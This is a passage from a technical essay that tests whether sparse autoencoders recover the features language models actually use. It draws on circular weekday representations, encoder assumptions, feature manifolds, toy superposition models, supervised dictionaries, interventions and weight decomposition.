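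His main example is the days of the week. Language models such as Mistral and Llama represent them as points around a circle, in calendar order. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, not counting rotations and reflections, so a random arrangement would have a 1 in 360 chance of being in calendar order. Researchers who examined enough groups of features could find a match like this by chance, but the months also form a circle, and twelve months have nearly 20 million possible arrangements.

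A sparse model can describe the days of the week exactly with seven columns, one active at a time, but it doesn't describe why the order of the days matters. Suppose a later layer computes "tomorrow" by rotating the circle by a seventh of a turn. If we swapped the directions for Tuesday and Friday, the codes would be just as sparse and the dictionary would contain the same columns, but the layer would output Friday as the day after Monday. The layer computes with an angle in a plane, and the seven columns only mark where the data fall on the circle.

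Mendel's point is therefore mostly about the third claim, that the network uses the recovered features. The weekday example is compatible with a sparse description existing, and even with that description being unique. But it is evidence against the sources being independent, because a token that means Monday doesn't mean Tuesday.

### How the encoder decides which concepts an SAE can find

An SAE adds its own assumptions to those of the generative model. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these assumptions for several encoders from the region of activation space in which each unit is active. A unit can respond exclusively to one concept only if its region can contain that concept's activations and exclude all others.

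| Encoder | How it chooses active units | Concepts it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sets negative values to zero | Those that a flat boundary separates from everything else |
| JumpReLU | Sets values below a learned threshold to zero | The same |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest values | Those that differ in angle, and that all need about the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Compares distances to learned points | Those that are far apart |

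Hindupur and colleagues designed the last of these, the Sparsemax Distance Encoder, for concepts that don't have flat boundaries or equal dimensions. Each unit has a prototype, a point in activation space. The encoder computes the squared distance from the activation to every prototype, multiplies by −λ, and applies sparsemax, which finds the closest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. With λ = 1 and squared distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 2, the code is (0.7, 0.3, 0). The code has a single active unit when the activation is much closer to one prototype than to any other, and many active units when many prototypes are about equally close.

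Their simplest test used clusters of points in a plane, some near the origin and others further out. One inner cluster couldn't be separated from the rest by a straight line. They scored units by F1, as in the planted-feature tests. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate and at most about 0.5 on that inner cluster. SpaDE scored 1 on both. In another test, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension.

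SpaDE also did best on activations from real networks. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its best units matched the parts of speech perfectly. In DINOv2, a vision model, it had the best-matching units for all ten image classes tested, with perfect scores for four. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the usual plots of error against sparsity are not enough to compare SAEs, because two SAEs can do equally well on them and find different concepts.

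These tests suit SpaDE because the concepts are clusters or classes and each example belongs to only one of them, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. Language features, however, are supposed to combine. SpaDE's codes add up to 1, so its reconstruction (apart from a constant) is a weighted average of dictionary columns. This amounts to a different generative model, in which activations are convex mixtures of a few nearby points, or prototypes. To represent a quoted French word, SpaDE would need a prototype close to that combination, whereas the additive model can reuse its French and quotation directions. With dozens of features active on each token, the number of combinations would soon exceed any feasible number of prototypes.

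The results show that finding units that match human concepts isn't strong evidence for an SAE's assumptions. ReLU, TopK and SpaDE all returned units that matched some concepts, but their assumptions can't all be true of the same activations.

### Other generative models

The mildest change to the sparse model is to let features have more than one dimension. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write an activation as

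x = S₁f₁ + S₂f₂ + …

where each Sᵢ is a matrix whose columns span feature i's own subspace, and fᵢ is a short vector that is zero for most tokens. If every feature has one dimension, this is the ordinary sparse model. A weekday feature would have two. The model keeps sparsity and addition but gives up the idea that each feature has a single direction.

When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, the SAEs could slightly lower their loss by "tiling" the circle with more and more columns, each active on a shorter arc. An SAE may therefore use extra capacity to divide a circle more finely instead of finding new features, so the number of columns it uses is a poor measure of the number of features in the data.

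In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) propose that activations lie near curved surfaces, and that this explains the constant term in Gao and colleagues' formula. Any k active columns span a flat subspace with at most k dimensions. A surface that bends through more than k dimensions will leave that subspace, and the gap grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from the point of contact. A single circle leaves no such gap when k = 2, because it lies in a plane.

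They tested the idea on 150 artificial surfaces with 4 to 16 dimensions, placed in a 128-dimensional space. They trained SAEs with k = 32 and up to 4,096 columns on each surface. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, curvature alone accounted for 51% of the variation in the widest SAE's error, and dimension alone for 23%. How quickly the error fell as columns were added depended mainly on dimension. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly, but this isn't evidence for sparse features, because 32 active columns are more than enough to cover a flat surface with at most 16 dimensions.

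Zaher and colleagues used 844 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. They estimated each layer's curvature and dimension from one set of texts, without using an SAE, and measured the SAEs' reconstruction error on another. A regression on curvature and dimension predicted how much widening an SAE would reduce this error in layers it hadn't been fitted to, with R² values of 0.83 and 0.96 for the two models. Predictions from layer depth alone were less accurate. Only six layers had enough SAEs to estimate a constant term. Among those six, the term was larger where curvature and dimension were higher.

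This is the most direct evidence here for an alternative to the sparse model, since the geometry was measured independently of the features. But the curvature estimate may not distinguish the two models. It measures how far neighbouring activations depart from a local flat fit. Sparse mixtures occupy a huge number of flat pieces that meet at angles, so neighbours from different pieces could also look like a curved surface. None of the artificial data sets were sparse mixtures. Applying the same estimates to planted features like those in SynthSAEBench would show whether curvature distinguishes the models.

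The model can also be checked against the order of tokens. Suppose that 2% of tokens are French. If the model draws each token's code independently, two neighbouring tokens will both be French 0.04% of the time. The real figure would be close to 2%, since French words mostly occur in French passages. A model of activations in context would have to let each code depend on earlier tokens. Adding this dependence needn't change the dictionary, so failing this check would weaken the case for the recovered directions much less than failing to reproduce a circle would.

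### Could an approximate model still find real directions?

Defenders of SAEs can accept most of these failures. They might argue that every useful scientific model is false in some respects, and that a sparse model that describes 80% of an activation may still recover the right directions. The elliptical example with slightly stretched activations supports this, because the directions of greatest kurtosis did not change even though the data violated independence.

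To turn this defence into a guarantee, suppose that each activation is a sparse mixture with true dictionary A, plus a part that the model leaves out. Let L(D) be the lowest average error that dictionary D can achieve on the real activations, and L₀(D) the lowest it could achieve if we removed the unmodelled part. Suppose that, for every dictionary, the unmodelled part adds the same constant c to the error, give or take at most ε. If D̂ is the dictionary with the lowest error on the real data, then

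L₀(D̂) ≤ L(D̂) − c + ε ≤ L(A) − c + ε ≤ L₀(A) + 2ε

So D̂ fits the sparse part almost as well as the true dictionary does. If every dictionary with a column more than, say, 10 degrees from every true column fits the sparse part more than 2ε worse than the true dictionary does, then every column of D̂ is within 10 degrees of a true one.

This argument does not depend on c, the size of the leftover error. Diffuse noise could make up half of an activation without changing which dictionary is best, as long as it worsens every dictionary's fit equally. Even a small error does not single out one dictionary if others fit just as well. For example, rotated dictionaries fit the time-of-year circle equally well, so the defence would support the plane of the circle but not the directions within it.

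The requirement on ε could be strict. Suppose 32 perpendicular features of equal strength make up 80% of an activation's variance, and the other 20% is unmodelled. If the typical activation has length 1, each feature contributes a vector of length 0.16, while the unmodelled part has length 0.45, nearly three times as much. If the unmodelled part is unrelated to a feature, it averages out over the thousands of tokens where the feature is active. But if the unmodelled part includes a component with 10% of its length that always points in the same direction, perpendicular to the feature, when the feature is active, the recovered column will be off by 16 degrees. To keep the column's cosine similarity with the true direction above 0.95, this systematic component must stay below about 12% of the unmodelled part's length.

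Engels and colleagues' results are a reason not to take this for granted, since about half of the error in their SAEs was a linear function of the activation. An analyst also can't find the systematic part by averaging an SAE's errors over the tokens where a column is active. If those errors, weighted by the column's code values, pointed consistently in one direction, turning the column that way would reduce the loss, so training moves the column until they no longer do. In the distribution of activations, something that always accompanies a feature is part of the feature's direction. Separating the two requires information about how the network produced the activation or what later layers do with it.

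## What evidence about training and computation could support the assumption?

Researchers can also look for support outside the distribution of activations, in what training favours and in how the later layers compute.

### Small networks trained on sparse features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to pass many variables through a few dimensions. Such a network receives a list s of m source values, compresses it to an activation x = As with only n dimensions, and tries to recover the sources:

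ŝ = ReLU(Aᵀx + b)

Each source is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Training adjusts A and b to minimise the average of Σ Iᵢ(sᵢ − ŝᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of source i.

With five sources and two dimensions, the network stored more sources as they became sparser. When the sources were never zero, it stored the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each source was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more sources than it had dimensions.

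An even smaller case, with two equally important sources and a single dimension, shows why. Each source is non-zero with probability p. The network can store one source perfectly and always output the average value of the other, for a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can store both in opposite directions, as x = s₁ − s₂. The ReLU then recovers both exactly unless both are non-zero, and the loss is p²/3.

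| Chance that a source is non-zero | Cost of dropping one source | Cost of storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.057 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0008 |

Storing both is better whenever p is below 4/7.

Elhage and colleagues built sparse sources into their data because they had no true features to work from. The activation is the product As, where s is the vector of sources and A is the matrix of their directions. This holds for any A, so the activation was a sparse mixture before training began, and the experiment couldn't have shown otherwise. Training only determined which sources the network kept and how it arranged their directions. The result therefore supports the conditional claim that if a network needs many variables that are rarely non-zero, ordinary training can give it an overcomplete dictionary.

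Elhage and colleagues justify planting sparse sources by pointing out that most features of the world are rare. For example, most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King. This claim is reasonable for text, but it needs its own evidence, and they say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) still assumes sparse inputs, and distinguishes full representation, in which the network stores every source, from partial representation, in which some columns of A shrink to nearly zero. With partial representation, even a perfect analysis of the activations would miss some sources.

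In the toy model's two-source case, storing both sources increases the loss only when they occur together. Under this account of superposition, training should therefore let concepts overlap more readily if they exclude each other. If concepts that often occur together overlapped just as much in a real network, avoiding interference couldn't determine how the network arranges them.

### From variables in the world to sparse codes

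A more ambitious argument tries to derive sparse mixtures from the way data arise. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, suppose that hidden variables produce the data through some complicated function. For images, one variable might record whether an elephant is present. They then argue as follows:

1. Training a network to classify the data makes its activations a linear function of the hidden variables.
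2. If the variables are sparse, sparse coding can recover them from the activations, even if there are more variables than dimensions.
3. Nobody knows the true variables, so researchers judge the recovery by how readable the results are.

The first step relies on a 2024 theorem by Reizinger and colleagues, which applies to a network that reaches the lowest possible classification loss on data produced in a particular way. The second relies on compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. K-sparse codes with m entries need about k log(m/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor. For 40 active features out of 4,096, that is about 185, well below the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M. So a layer of that size probably has room for such codes, though this doesn't show that it contains any.

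The assumption that hidden variables generate the data comes before the first step, and Klindt and colleagues admit that it is "somewhat controversial." They offer an alternative in which the variables are features extracted from the data, so they don't have to claim that nature works by drawing values for a list of concepts. Both versions still need the variables to be sparse, which they consider likely because each image contains only a few of all possible objects.

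The first two steps also make conflicting assumptions, as they acknowledge. The theorem assumes as many dimensions as variables, but superposition means there are fewer dimensions than variables. The theories behind the theorem also often assume dense variables on a sphere. Zhou and Klindt's later theorem covers both steps, but it too assumes sparsity.

The third step assumes that the true variables are more readable than any mixture of them. If they aren't, a readable result could still be a mixture. Klindt and colleagues also show that readability tests depend on context. A person asked to find the odd one out among "apple", "orange" and "android" might choose "android" as the only one that isn't a fruit, or "orange" as the only one unrelated to operating systems.

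Experiments can at least test the assumption of linear mixing. Klindt and colleagues gave a vision model pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The sum of the first two activations was similar to the third. They report a significant result on ten further examples, using the similarity between the two single-object activations as the baseline.

This baseline is easy to beat. Suppose the activations for the elephant and the ball are perpendicular and equally long, and the combined picture produces the same activation as the elephant alone. The sum would still have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the activation for the combined picture, while the baseline would be 0. A better test is whether the sum predicts the combined activation more accurately than either part does. Passing that test would support addition but not sparsity, because dense variables can also add up.

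A sum of simple concepts also can't represent which properties go together. A picture of a blue triangle and a red square has the same sum as a picture of a red triangle and a blue square. If a layer's activations distinguish the two pictures, the layer must represent something more, such as a separate feature for "blue triangle". The sparse model could accommodate that by adding columns, but the sources would then no longer be the simple concepts the argument started from.

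### Does the sparsity belong to the text or to the network?

Even if the world described by a text consists of sparse features, the network may not compute with them. For example, the early layers of a network that draws animals might turn each request into fifty numbers, such as body size, leg length and furriness, and the later layers might draw using only those numbers. An SAE trained on the later layers would probably return columns for "giraffe", "elephant" and other popular animals, because the activations cluster around them. The SAE's codes would be sparse and its columns readable, but no step in the later layers would depend on whether the animal is a giraffe.

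In this example, the sparsity comes from the requests, much as the token features in transformers with random weights come from the text.

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a language model has to predict many kinds of text, such as recipes, court judgments, Latin exercises and computer programs, and that each kind needs its own variables. There are probably far more of these variables than the layer has dimensions, and few of them matter for any one token. Leg length, for example, may be a dense variable in descriptions of animals, but it is irrelevant to a tax form. Training therefore favors representing sparse features, because doing so lowers the model's loss.

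I find this reply convincing as an argument for some kind of sparsity, but not for one direction per feature. It suggests that a token activates a few groups of variables, and that all the variables within a group may be active together. This is closer to Michaud and colleagues' model, in which each feature has its own subspace. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also notes that some readable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, though sparse coding can still help find them.

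An SAE could describe 1,000 kinds of animal with 1,000 columns, one active at a time, or with columns for the fifty underlying numbers. With k = 32, it couldn't use all fifty numbers at once, so the sparsity constraint would favour one column per kind of animal, regardless of which description the network uses in its computation.

A researcher could test which description the later layers use by setting the activation to a combination that never occurs in the data, such as a giraffe's proportions with short legs. If the network draws a short-legged giraffe, the later layers are using the proportions. If it draws the nearest familiar animal, they may be using the categories.

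### Directions from labels

Such a test requires directions for both kinds of variable, which labels can provide without a sparsity penalty. The simplest method is to average the activations for which a concept is present and subtract the overall average.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for a task in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this computation through the network and found that it depends on the correct name, the repeated name and the order in which they first appear. Makelov and colleagues therefore approximated each activation as

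x ≈ x̄ + u(correct name) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

where x̄ is the average activation and each u is a difference of averages. For example, u(correct name = Mary) is the average over prompts whose answer is "Mary", minus x̄.

They compared this supervised dictionary with SAEs in three ways:

- Replace the real activations with their reconstructions, and check whether GPT-2 still prefers the correct name.
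- Remove the reconstruction, leaving only the average and the error, and check whether the preference disappears.
- Change one attribute by subtracting its old vector and adding a new one, and check whether GPT-2 predicts the same next token as when it receives the real activation from a correspondingly altered prompt.

The supervised dictionary did well on all three. Standard SAEs trained on these prompts did well on the first two but much worse on the third. Two newer designs, including TopK, edited attributes about as well as the supervised dictionary while changing only two columns. Standard SAEs did poorly on all three when trained on ordinary web text, the kind of broad text researchers normally use.

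These results are good evidence that a short additive description exists for this task and that the network uses it. The description could have failed, for instance if the vector for "Mary" had depended on where the name appeared in the sentence. But the results provide little evidence about sparsity. Each activation has three active vectors because Makelov and colleagues described each prompt by three attributes. They also set how often each name occurred when they generated the prompts.

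The results also don't support the claim that the sparse dictionary is unique. Makelov and colleagues point out that a dictionary with about 100,000 columns, one for each combination of names and order, could represent every prompt with a single active column. It would be sparser than the supervised dictionary but useless for changing one attribute at a time.

Their SAEs also split the order of the names, which has only two possible values, into ten or more features. Each feature was active on a small group of prompts, and the groups had no obvious meaning. SAEs with different seeds or training data split the order in ways that were more similar than expected by chance, so the splitting wasn't just an accident of training. In a simulation with two Gaussian clusters, an SAE with many columns had a lower loss than one with a column for each cluster.

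SAEs can also miss variables that the network uses. In one of GPT-2's attention heads, the correct name and the repeated name affected the model's answer about equally, but the correct name had slightly larger vectors. SAEs found a reasonably accurate feature for up to 85% of the correct names and at most 10% of the repeated ones. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the correct-name vectors, the SAEs found features for more of the repeated names.

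To test sparsity itself, researchers would need to label many concepts in natural text. They could then measure how often each concept occurs, which concepts occur together, and how much activations vary along a concept's direction on tokens where the concept is absent. If 40 features of equal strength are active in 768 dimensions and their directions are roughly random, interference should produce values along that direction with a standard deviation of about 0.23 times the strength of one feature. A much wider spread would suggest that the direction carries a dense variable.

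Estimating the directions is harder in natural text. If 20% of quoted words are French, compared with 5% of other words, the difference between the average activations for quoted and unquoted words is the quotation direction plus 0.15 times the French direction. Regression on both labels can separate the two directions, but only if someone has labelled the French words.

The larger limitation is that humans choose the labels, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers will find dense variables if they label nouns, verbs and sentence length, sparse ones if they label famous people, and dependent ones, by definition, if they label both "dog" and "golden retriever". To keep their choice of labels from deciding the result, they could choose the labels before looking at the activations and report how much of the activation the labelled concepts leave unexplained.

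### What changing an activation can show

To test whether a network uses a direction d of length 1, a researcher can intervene by adding αd to an activation, running the remaining layers and recording how the output changes. For a small α, the change in any one output is approximately

α(g · d)

where g is the gradient, the direction in which a small step changes that output fastest.

By this formula, almost every direction has some effect, because almost none is exactly perpendicular to g. A recovered direction's effect should therefore be compared with the effects of random directions. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has about 1/√768, or 3.6%, of the largest possible effect. If a recovered direction has a similar effect, the intervention is not evidence that the network uses that direction in particular. The random directions should also be drawn to match the covariance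 of the activations. Otherwise, they will mostly point where activations hardly vary, and a recovered direction will outperform them too easily.

Makelov and colleagues included a control of this kind by freezing an SAE's dictionary at its random starting directions. This SAE was significantly worse at editing names and their order. They also tested GPT-2 on predicting the end of a range of years. Swapping as few as two SAE columns gave the same prediction as swapping in the real activation 90% of the time. The predictions agreed 38% of the time without any intervention, so the edit accounts for only the 52-point difference.

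But a large effect doesn't make d a basic unit. Suppose two perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂ each change an output by 1. Their mixture, (d₁ + d₂)/√2, has the same length but changes the output by 1.41. Ranking directions by effect size would therefore put the mixture above both of its parts.

Larger changes to an activation can be more informative, because later layers don't respond to them linearly. A researcher could vary the activation along d₁ and d₂ together and map where the network's behaviour changes abruptly. If the behaviour changes whenever the activation passes a certain value along d₁, whatever its value along d₂, the network treats d₁ as a separate variable. If the behaviour depends only on the sum of the two values, the network uses the diagonal. This test would distinguish the two versions of the four-point example, which the distribution of activations could not.

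It is also risky to conclude that the network ignores a direction because changing it has no effect. In the name-completion task, GPT-2 has backup attention heads, which make experiments on a single component harder to interpret. Other components can have opposite effects that cancel when a researcher removes both. The evidence against use would be convincing if changing recovered directions had no more effect than changing matched random ones across many contexts, including when researchers change several at once.

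Liu and Deng (2026) argue in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that SAE features take on some of their computational roles from the SAE's training objective, and that the usual interpretations overlook this. So a direction can affect the network's output even though it became a separate feature partly because of the SAE's objective. They study features in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 through the network's weights, and check their conclusions by removing features. Their method doesn't need activation data, but it starts from SAE features, so it can't provide independent evidence that those features are the right units.

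### Splitting up the weights

More independent support might come from methods that decompose the weights of a network without asking for sparse activations. They write a weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Given an input activation x, component c adds u_c to the output, scaled by v_c · x. The output is therefore Σ (v_c · x)u_c, a weighted sum of fixed directions, as in the sparse generative model.

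The weights alone can't determine the components. If the vectors u_c and v_c are the columns of U and V, then W = UVᵀ = (UR)(R⁻¹Vᵀ) for any invertible matrix R, so different components can give the same weights, just as rotated sources fitted the same covariance. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) acknowledges this ambiguity and resolves it by matching components to activation features, such as those of an SAE. Matching may make the components easier to understand, but then their agreement with SAE features isn't independent evidence.

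Other methods choose components by how simply they explain the computation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) derives its objective from minimum description length. It looks for components that approximately add up to the network's weights, and minimises the total complexity of those used on each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) also looks for components that add up to the weights, with as few as possible used on each input.

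In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained a second network to estimate how important each component is for each token. They trained the decomposition to keep the model's output unchanged when they switched the unimportant components partly or fully off, in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do the most damage. Further penalties favoured few important components per token, and components that are important on few tokens.

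The decomposition used about 10,000 components, of which 205 were important for an average token. A few were important for almost every token, including two that direct attention to recent tokens (96.7% and 99.8% of tokens), so the penalties didn't make every mechanism look sparse.

The table shows how well the decomposed model predicted text. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to predict text equally well.

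| Components switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the rest switched on by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The important components keep most, but not all, of the model's ability to predict text. The decomposition is also vulnerable to a search for harmful combinations, which changed the model's output moderately after 20 steps and drastically after 160.

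As a practical test, Bushnaq and colleagues edited one component that was active on the first character of an emoticon so that the model would continue with "o", as in ":o". The edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. They say they chose this task because the model seemed to have dedicated components for it.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that decomposing weights requires fewer assumptions than training a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input using a few active units. Every combination of components is a possible set of weights for the original network, whereas a transcoder can compute things that the original layer couldn't. This is an advantage, but weight decomposition and SAEs still share an assumption about simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms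 equally on every input, and their objective rewards decompositions that use few. The figure of 205 components per token is therefore partly a result of the method. Decomposing networks that need most of their mechanisms on every input, or that have random weights, would show how low the method can push this figure when the computation isn't sparse.

The assumption is about sparse activations, which sparse use of the weights doesn't imply. Unlike an inactive source, an unimportant component can have a large value of v_c · x, as long as removing it doesn't affect the final output. Sparse use of the weights could still support the weaker claim that the part of each activation that matters to later layers is a sparse sum.

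Bushnaq and colleagues compared their components with transcoders on accuracy, readability and splitting. Similar accuracy and readability wouldn't show that the two methods find the same directions, but the methods differed clearly on splitting. When the team varied the number of available components from half to four times the original number, the decomposition always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, whereas transcoders used almost every unit they were given.

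The time-of-year circle shows why. Suppose a layer copies the circle's plane to its output. Six components along evenly spaced lines could each copy the dates near their own line, with January and July sharing one, so each date would need only one active component. But if all six were active, the output would be three times too large, so this decomposition fails the test. Two perpendicular components pass it, although most dates need both.

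An SAE would instead divide the circle into months, so the circle is a useful test of whether two methods agree only because both prefer simple descriptions. If a weight decomposition of a real network returned a separate component for each month, and removing each component affected only its own month, the result would be hard to explain by that shared preference. It would suggest that the network itself handles the months separately.
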